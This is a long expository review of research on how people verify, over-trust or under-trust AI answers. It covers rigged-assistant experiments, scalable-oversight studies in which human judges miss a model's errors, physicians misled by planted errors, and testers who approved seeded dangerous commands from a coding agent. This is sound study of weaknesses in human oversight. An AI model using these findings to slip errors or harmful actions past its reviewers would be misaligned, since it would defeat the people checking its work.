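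In study 2, participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, against 37.7 for those without AI. Answering is the correct choice for someone who really has a 73.5 per cent chance of being right, so the participants with AI seem to have gone wrong mainly by believing the advice, rather than by failing to ask themselves whether they knew enough. This inference is loose, because people without AI also answered most of the questions, despite an average confidence well below 50.

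Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must have led them to give up answers they would have got right on their own. Among participants with no money at stake in studies 2 to 4, those without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, and those with AI got only 9.2 per cent. Someone who copied all 18 stored answers would score about 6 per cent, because one of them, that the turtle is green, counted as acceptable. The average score was 7 per cent when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake.

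### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not. Their 199 participants installed a browser extension that logged which web pages they opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the questions and wrong for the other three. A button opened a web search for the question, and participants could also use any other site or chatbot. They earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

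Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. When asked afterwards how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, more than the 54 who visited websites for only some questions. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because some people checked by consulting another AI or questioning the chatbot further.

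Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answer, which is unsurprising because they couldn't know it was wrong until they had checked. But which question it was answering made no measurable difference either. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

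Those judgements of difficulty were a poor guide. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them avoid errors but also led them to reject correct answers.

More surprisingly, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This experiment recorded verification separately from the final answer, so it can show when people checked but failed to detect the error. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people had already seen the chatbot's answer and stopped looking once they found one source that agreed with it.

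Another reason is probably that the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but many web pages wrongly describe a better-known 2006 study of elephants as the first. A person who checked the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily find a page confirming it. Searching may work much better when one authoritative document contains the answer, like the market report that the employee with the invented sales figure could have checked.

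People who tended to consult other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative way to verify answers, but their data give it only limited support. A participant who consulted more AI sources than usual on a particular question was no more likely to get it right, so the advantage may reflect the kind of person who seeks a second opinion. When the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, using other AI sources reliably predicted accuracy when the first chatbot was right but not when it was wrong, which is when a second opinion was needed.

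The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis. These participants were more likely to agree with wrong answers than those who saw a neutral version, but no more or less likely to check them.

The sample probably differs from ordinary users, because most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. Some of those who stayed may have used another browser to avoid the tracking. The logs also record only which pages people opened, not what they read there.

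### Inattention, misplaced trust or sensible delegation

Asking "How confident are you about your answer?" after each question resembles an accuracy prompt, although none of the researchers intended it as one. If people accepted wrong answers mainly because they forgot to think about accuracy, this question should have helped. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants gave one overall confidence rating at the end and rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers. In study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and those without pay or feedback rejected 20.0 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues found no benefit in study 2 either, where people rated their confidence six times and almost never declined to answer. These comparisons span different experiments, and the ratings came after each answer rather than before it, but the results still count against the idea that a reminder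 alone would have fixed the problem.

Lack of effort seems to explain part of the result on the puzzles. When Shaw and Nave added pay and feedback, the share of puzzles solved by people working without AI rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Many participants must therefore have been capable of arithmetic they hadn't bothered to do. Thinking harder helped less on the film questions, where paying people without AI for accuracy raised their scores by about 6 points in study 2 and not at all in studies 3 and 4.

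People can also stop to think and then accept a wrong answer anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with an assistant that contained planted errors. One task was to rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. One cluster of nine people who relied heavily on the AI paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted what the assistant told them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation followed by trust. A pause can have other causes, but these participants don't seem to have accepted the first answer without thinking.

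Trust fits more of the evidence. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more trusting people were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both teams measured trust after the tasks, so the tasks themselves may have influenced the ratings. For example, someone who has just caught a chatbot making several mistakes will probably report less trust in chatbots.

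Whether this trust was misplaced depends on what the participants could have known. The researchers hadn't told participants that they had rigged the assistant, and most participants got no feedback. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Under the standard that Passi and colleagues favour, trusting the assistant was appropriate for anyone who could reasonably expect it to do better than they would.

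The assistant raised average accuracy in most groups, even though it was wrong half the time. In study 1, accuracy across the assistant's right and wrong answers averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent without AI. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points in study 2, with and without the time limit, and in the ordinary group in study 3. The exception was the group with pay and feedback, who were already more accurate on their own than the assistant was. They solved 63.3 per cent of the puzzles with AI and 64.2 per cent without.

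Delegation is harder to defend in the film experiments, where AI made people less accurate overall. Participants could reasonably have expected a chatbot to know what colour a football team wears in a popular film, but had less reason to expect it to know what car a character drives in an Italian comedy. When money was at stake, they could have declined without penalty. Still, the experiments don't show how likely participants thought the AI was to be right. Asking them to estimate this before they decided what to do with its answer would distinguish misplaced trust from carelessness much better than counting wrong answers does.

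### What a faulty assistant tells us about a reliable one

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The same doubt applies to all three sets of experiments, because few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time.

The high error rate may matter less than it seems, though, because most participants couldn't detect it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who had received more wrong answers were about as confident as those who had received fewer. Yazan and colleagues found that whether the chatbot was right on the first question did not reliably predict how people treated its later answers. After six or seven questions without feedback, people were probably still acting on expectations they had formed by using other assistants, which were right much more often.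 They might therefore accept wrong answers about as readily from an ordinary assistant.

The consequences would be very different. If people behaved as they did in study 1, their average accuracy with an assistant that gave wrong answers at a rate $e$ would be

$$71.0 - 39.5e \text{ per cent}$$

If the assistant was wrong 5 per cent of the time, participants would solve about 69 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 45.8 per cent on their own. They would do worse with the assistant than without it only if it was wrong more than about 64 per cent of the time. For participants with pay and feedback, who solved more puzzles on their own, the limit is about 47 per cent. But even when the assistant improved their average, people would still miss most of its errors. At the rate in study 1, if an assistant gave 50 wrong answers in 1,000 consultations, users would accept about 40 of them.

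The benefit of feedback is less likely to carry over to more accurate assistants. Immediate feedback made participants in study 3 more selective, but half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so participants could quickly learn that following it often led to mistakes. With an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, people who accepted its answers would be told they were right 19 times out of 20, and they might learn to accept everything.

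## Experiments on people whose task is to judge accuracy

People working on puzzles or film questions wanted an answer, and they judged the assistant only to get one. In other experiments, people's only task is to judge accuracy. Researchers show them a claim or an AI's answer, often warn them that it may be wrong, and ask whether it is right. A reminder to think about accuracy can add little here, because the task already asks them to do so. If people still accept wrong claims or answers, something other than inattention must explain most of those errors.

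In Study 6 of Pennycook and colleagues, people rated each headline before deciding whether to share it. The results already suggested this, but participants could rely only on their own knowledge. Newer experiments let people search the web, read cited sources or question the AI, so they can show both whether people check and whether checking works.

### Judging a model that knows more than its judges

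Developers need people to rate answers that those people could not have produced themselves. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker but trusted judge, such as a person, reliably check a more capable model's output. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on people who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

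In study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned a chatbot, and then gave a final probability. They could not look anything up. The researchers chose questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers before chatting.

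Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have reached 75 per cent by copying the model's direct answers.

Participants fell short because they lost more by departing from the model's right answers than they gained by departing from its wrong ones, not because they trusted it blindly. Its direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and people got 72 of these right, or 38 per cent. To reach 71 per cent overall, they must have got about 82 per cent of the other questions right, so they missed the model's right answer about 18 per cent of the time. They were twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one, but right answers were three times as common. The 72 successes slightly overstate how well people corrected the model, because in 20 of those conversations the chatbot supported the right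 answer, even though its direct answer had been wrong. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, which was 73 per cent against 69 per cent for the other group. Their final probabilities were also further from the truth on average, probably because the arguments made them less sure of the model's answers, most of which were right.

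Participants in Study 2 had more time and better evidence. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again right 75 per cent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

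People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list of questions and 74 per cent without it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. The two possible translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The AI-written list also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both. A person who looked it up would find that the AI had translated it correctly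 but learn nothing about which option was right.

The experiment doesn't prove that bias was the cause. The questions were hard, and even an unbiased search can turn up misleading evidence. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent, so seeing one did not clearly make people less accurate. It may have made their scores more similar, though. Two of the ten scored about 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. With only ten people, this only hints that seeing an AI's answer brings both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy.

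An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had more encouraging results. People who talked with a model did better than the model alone or people alone, both on exam-style knowledge questions and on reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On the knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the gap was larger in a second dataset. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

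That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches an error that takes checking to find. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30 per cent of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, of which 70 per cent are right. Together they score 79 per cent. The advantage shrinks as models learn more of what previously only the people knew.

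The reanalysis has a weakness too, since hard questions might both lengthen conversations and lead to wrong answers. The pattern did not appear in the reading task, where the gain from working with the model remains unexplained.

Recchia and colleagues' participants judged only models from 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. This doesn't necessarily make judging easier, because many of the successful participants in study 1 relied on catching contradictions, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong. When raters repeatedly approve the same kind of mistake and a developer trains on their judgements, the model learns to make that mistake more often.

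### Too little weight and too little work

Participants in study 1 rejected the AI's right answers often enough to do worse than the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this kind of underreliance much more precisely in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements marked 80 per cent were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned after each judgement whether the statement was true.

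Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as if they had followed the AI (73.3 per cent). They did better than the AI when its estimate was between about 33 and 69 per cent, and worse when the estimate was closer to 0 or 100. At an estimate of 50 per cent, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62 per cent of the time.

People also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement marked certainly true than on one marked 50 per cent likely to be true.

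People can seem to both trust and distrust an AI, working less because of its estimate but also giving that estimate too little weight. These happen at different stages. The estimate first affects how much evidence people gather, and they then have to combine that evidence with the estimate. Someone who sees a confident estimate may look for only a few seconds and find little evidence, but then treat it as stronger than it is.

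A simple model represents the second stage. If $x$ is the AI's probability that a statement is true, $s$ is the probability that a person's own evidence supports, and $p$ is the person's final judgement, then

$$\operatorname{logit} p = b\,\operatorname{logit} x + c\,\operatorname{logit} s + \text{constant}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the best weights are $b = c = 1$. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

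Suppose true and false statements are equally common, an AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 80 per cent, and a person's own evidence suggests 30 per cent. Combining the two properly gives 63 per cent, so the person should answer "true". With the participants' weights, the result is 44 per cent, and the person answers "false".

The researchers calculate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The drop in effort harmed accuracy less, because the time people saved had been producing little useful evidence.

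Agarwal and colleagues use these results to divide the decisions between people and the AI. For each value of the AI's estimate, they compare how often people are right with how often the AI would be right alone, and assign the decision to whichever does better. Under this rule, the AI decides when its estimate is below 33 or above 69 per cent, and people decide the rest. In the second stage, they tested this arrangement against several others with about 2,000 new participants.

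| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people judge all of them with the AI's help, and it cut the human time per statement by more than half. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements, which are near 50 per cent and so give little information, made no significant difference.

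The researchers also calculated what would happen if people responded to estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model judged 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. The best arrangement would send 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, which would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. Giving a human reviewer the final say could therefore make results worse, although nobody has yet tested that prediction on people using the newer model.

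This division of labour requires a reliable probability for each decision. The employee's summary came with no such number, and its invented sales figure looked as certain as the real ones. The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, and no person would review the statements that the AI rates 95 per cent likely to be true, even though one in twenty of them is false. This may be acceptable for trivia from Wikipedia, but much less so for prescriptions.

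Two differences might explain why these participants resisted good advice when Shaw and Nave's accepted so much bad advice. These participants saw only a percentage, with no fluent explanation to persuade them, and they had feedback throughout, whereas most of Shaw and Nave's had none. Neither difference has been isolated, so the comparison doesn't show which one matters.

### Judging news with an AI's help

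An AI can also fail to help because people don't recognise how its verdicts are informative. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Under each headline, some participants saw a fact check by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, while others saw one written by people or none.

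ChatGPT correctly marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. Its checks still did not improve discernment (measured here by belief instead of sharing) among people asked which headlines they believed. Discernment fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points.

The explanation is probably that ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, marked 4 as false and gave no clear verdict on 13. Almost all the benefit of the human checks came from persuading people to believe true headlines. They hardly changed belief in false ones, which ChatGPT was good at identifying.

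ChatGPT's mistakes also misled people. Belief in the true headlines it marked as false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. DeVerna and colleagues rightly count both changes as harmful, but the second was not foolish, because 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Anyone who disbelieved the headlines it marked as false and believed all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40. But people couldn't have known that the "unsure" headlines were usually true unless they already knew which headlines were true.

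Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to judge news better by discussing it with an AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, which they presented at the CHI 2026 conference, describes their month-long study at the MIT Media Lab, in which 67 people judged whether pairs of pictures and headlines were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions, participants judged four pairs alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new pairs without it.

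The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. People who had started with a wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of the conversations, and people who had started with a right one almost always kept it. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so people would have produced much the same figures whether they judged its answers well or agreed with whatever it told them.

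The more widely reported result is that people's accuracy without the chatbot, tested after the conversations, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, because they missed more of the fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but people had already used the chatbot when they took the first of those tests. Comparing the judgements people made at the start of each session fits that description better, and it shows a fall of 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

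The study also had no control group working without the chatbot, so we can't tell whether the AI caused either decline. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as another possible cause. The result gives little support to the idea that discussing errors with an AI trains people to find them, but it is only weak evidence that these discussions make people worse at it.

### Physicians given faulty advice

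Professional reviewers can be misled even though they know their subject and are used to taking responsibility for their judgements. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

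| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would be about twice the average difference. The physicians could also ignore the AI. About 70 per cent in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

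The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of instruction, which is far more than an employer is likely to provide under the EU's AI literacy duty. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Every participant also had access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show that faulty advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone. Some of the difference between the groups may come from help that the second group didn't get.

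Experience seems to offer partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

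Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake and relied too little on AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study which estimated that radiologists gave an AI's probability a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.87 for their own evidence. They suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. The mammogram experiment shows that this isn't true of radiologists in general. Its radiologists may have come to trust the AI after ten correct suggestions in a row, or they may have found it easier to adopt a ready-made category than to work a probability into their own judgement.

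Neither of these experiments shows how physicians judged the evidence for the AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded those judgments in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with excerpts from the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their minds about their own. The instructions, repeated above every rating, told them to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

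Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they reconsidered their answers with the AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, their reading of the sources made a large difference to whether they kept their answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. Those who gave up their correct answers did so after considering whether the answer was right and examining evidence.

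The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random. Sources may look more supportive when a question is hard, and a physician who already accepts the AI's answer may read its sources more generously. Still, apparent support was a useful cue on average. When most of the physicians rating a question found support for the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they found none. The cue misled physicians in the few cases where the evidence for a wrong answer looked convincing.

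### Failures that remain

People who are asked to judge whether a claim is accurate may still not check it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants earned money for right answers and had a search link on the screen, but they reported using no outside source for 36 per cent of the statements. They skipped checks more often when the AI's confidence was high. That is partly sensible, but it becomes a problem when the AI's confidence doesn't reflect its accuracy, as with the employee's sales figure.

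These experiments best document a failure that happens after people start checking. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent 20 minutes on each question, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians had the sources in front of them. Both groups could find something true that seemed to support a false answer. More time and a stronger reminder would help only if people then looked for evidence that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

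Even people who gather good evidence have to decide how far to trust it over the AI. The four-step chain of considering, verifying, detecting and acting leaves out this decision, because in it a person either detects an error or doesn't. In practice, reviewers often only suspect an error. They can give that suspicion too little weight, as the radiologists with the mammograms probably did, or too much, as Agarwal and colleagues' participants did. Telling reviewers to be more careful could make them more likely to give it too much.

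These experiments barely test the last step, acting on a detected error. Participants could change an answer with a click, without holding up or annoying anyone. A reviewer who rejects a colleague's AI-written report an hour before the deadline risks missing the deadline and annoying the colleague.

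## What surveys, usage records and court cases show about real checking

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which answers would be wrong, and participants knew they were being studied. Evidence from ordinary use is messier and comes mostly from people's descriptions of their own habits, company logs of what users type and click, and mistakes that became public.

### What people say about their checking

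In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council, a US nonprofit that runs public-service campaigns, surveyed a sample of 1,503 Americans that resembled the national population. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 890 usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how people check AI results. Seventy-five per cent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did. Twenty-four per cent said they rarely or never checked.

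These answers cover much more than verification. Only 226 people, about a third of the number who said they checked, described comparing the AI's answer with another source. Others read the text for grammar, tone or relevance, which would not have exposed the employee's invented sales figure. The question was open-ended, so some people may compare sources but not have mentioned it.

Eleven per cent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may not check when errors are hard to spot.

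Some of the reasons people gave for not checking suggest they thought it wasn't worth the effort. They used AI for fun or for small tasks, or they wanted to be quick and saw checking as an extra step. One respondent trusted AI because it has "access to the entire internet". Others had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the results. Stopping can be sensible, but a person who stops checking also stops finding errors, so their trust will tend to last even if the assistant gets worse or the tasks get harder.

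Few of these people needed to be told that AI makes mistakes, since 70 per cent of the whole sample said it does so at least sometimes. When Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight wording they liked or disliked in sample notices, "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, and "AI can make mistakes" only about 1.5. Some people also wanted to know how to check. Kelley and colleagues advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings, but the exercise measured which wording people liked, and only trials can show which warnings change behaviour.

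*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of them. "Critical thinking" included setting a goal and rewording a request, so the 59 per cent does not measure how often people checked the output. Among the participants, 114 described comparing the output with outside sources, and 23 described opening the references it cited.

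The workers also explained what had kept them from thinking critically. The table lists each reason and which of the four steps in the chain it seems to affect.

| Reason | Workers who mentioned it (of 319) | Step affected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | Considering or verifying |
| Had trouble getting a better answer from the AI | 72 | Acting |
| Had trouble judging the answer, often for lack of knowledge | 58 | Verifying or detecting |
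| Thought the task was trivial | 55 | Considering or verifying |
| Lacked time | 44 | Verifying |
| Used the output only for a secondary purpose | 14 | Considering or verifying |
| Did not see it as part of the job | 11 | Verifying |

Inattention probably accounts for more unchecked output than the table suggests, because people can't easily report a question that never occurred to them. One worker came close to reporting this when he recalled that he had asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional and "just never thought about it". The other steps also matter. A salesperson with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results, and someone who wrote marketing copy left verification to another part of the team, which works if that part of the team knows about the arrangement.

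Confidence in the AI was the strongest predictor of whether workers reported thinking critically. Lee and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.69 for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, which corresponds to half the odds ($e^{-0.69} \approx 0.50$). An extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds. These are correlations in self-reported data, and workers may also have felt more confident in the AI on tasks that needed less scrutiny.

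Both surveys probably overstate how often people check, because checking is the respectable answer and because Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking whether they had done any. Self-reports still give some indication of who checks more than others. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about their habits verified more often and were more accurate when they checked facts. But a questionnaire can rank people correctly and still overstate how often they all check.

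### What users type and click

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a program to search 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant, for signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or questioning an answer. The conversations came from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

Users gave more direction in this work than users in other conversations did. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

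Anthropic suggests that a finished-looking document may make people think the work is done. It also suggests that artifacts may more often involve tasks in which facts matter less, such as designing a screen, and that users may test them elsewhere. A programmer who runs the code checks it better than one who asks Claude to explain it, but only the question appears in the conversation. Opening the market report and searching it for "14 per cent" wouldn't appear in the conversation either.

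The usage records can therefore show little checking without contradicting the surveys. They also count conversations, whereas Kelley and colleagues counted people, and someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that they check sometimes.

Web searches give more direct evidence of checking, because an AI summary often appears beside links to its sources. TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 people, in which 18 per cent of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary.

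Many of those searches were presumably for facts that weren't worth checking, and people who clicked may have wanted to read more rather than to check the summary. Pew also didn't randomly assign summaries to searches, so the questions may have differed between searches with and without them. Still, if people commonly verified AI summaries by opening the linked sources, the figure would be well above 1 per cent.

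### Approving an agent's commands

AI agents carry out tasks, so their users may have to approve actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. It may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. If $q$ is the share of commands that are harmful, $H$ the share of harmful commands a user rejects and $R$ the share of harmless ones they reject, then

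$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - [\,qH + (1-q)R\,]$$

Suppose 1 per cent of commands are harmful. Two very different users could then have the same approval rate.

| Invented example | Harmful commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | All commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 100% | 2% | 97% |
| User who rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to refuse. Their reason may be different here, though, because a user can reject a plan without finding an error in it if it isn't what they wanted.

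To test whether people catch harmful commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. This command was a seeded error, a known error placed among real items so that researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command.

That is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97 per cent. It also looks more like inattention than most of the failures in the question-answering experiments, because the request for permission was a reminder to check, and a tester who knew what the command did could have rejected it without looking anything up.

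However, the testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and the dangerous command never ran. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Repetition may have made the testers less attentive, or those who reached 50 requests before the planted command may have been clicking fastest from the start.

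A low rate of intervention can also reflect a different way of supervising. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5 per cent of its steps and experienced users about 9 per cent. Beginners were approving actions one at a time, while experienced users more often let the agent run and stepped in when something went wrong. Counting only approvals would therefore understate how much experienced users supervised, and counting only interruptions would understate how much beginners did.

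### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented content, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

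Charlotin's quarterly case count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, people now receive fewer invented citations, so the decline shows little about whether they check more.

Nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI, so we can't turn the total into a rate. The 2,334 cases would be about 0.2 per cent of a million filings, or about 0.02 per cent of ten million. Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database includes only invented citations that one person filed without checking and someone else caught, so it leaves out those that lawyers deleted before filing and those that the opposing side and the judge both missed.

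Courts probably produce so many known cases of unchecked AI output because litigation, unlike an office summary, involves an opponent who has a reason and the means to look up every citation.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee finds a similar pattern in a British collection that includes suspected cases. He provisionally attributes 64 per cent of entries to people or companies without a lawyer or to lawyers representing themselves, 18 per cent to lawyers acting for others, and the rest to mixed or unclear categories. He rightly warns that these figures can't be read as error rates for each group without knowing how many filings each group made.

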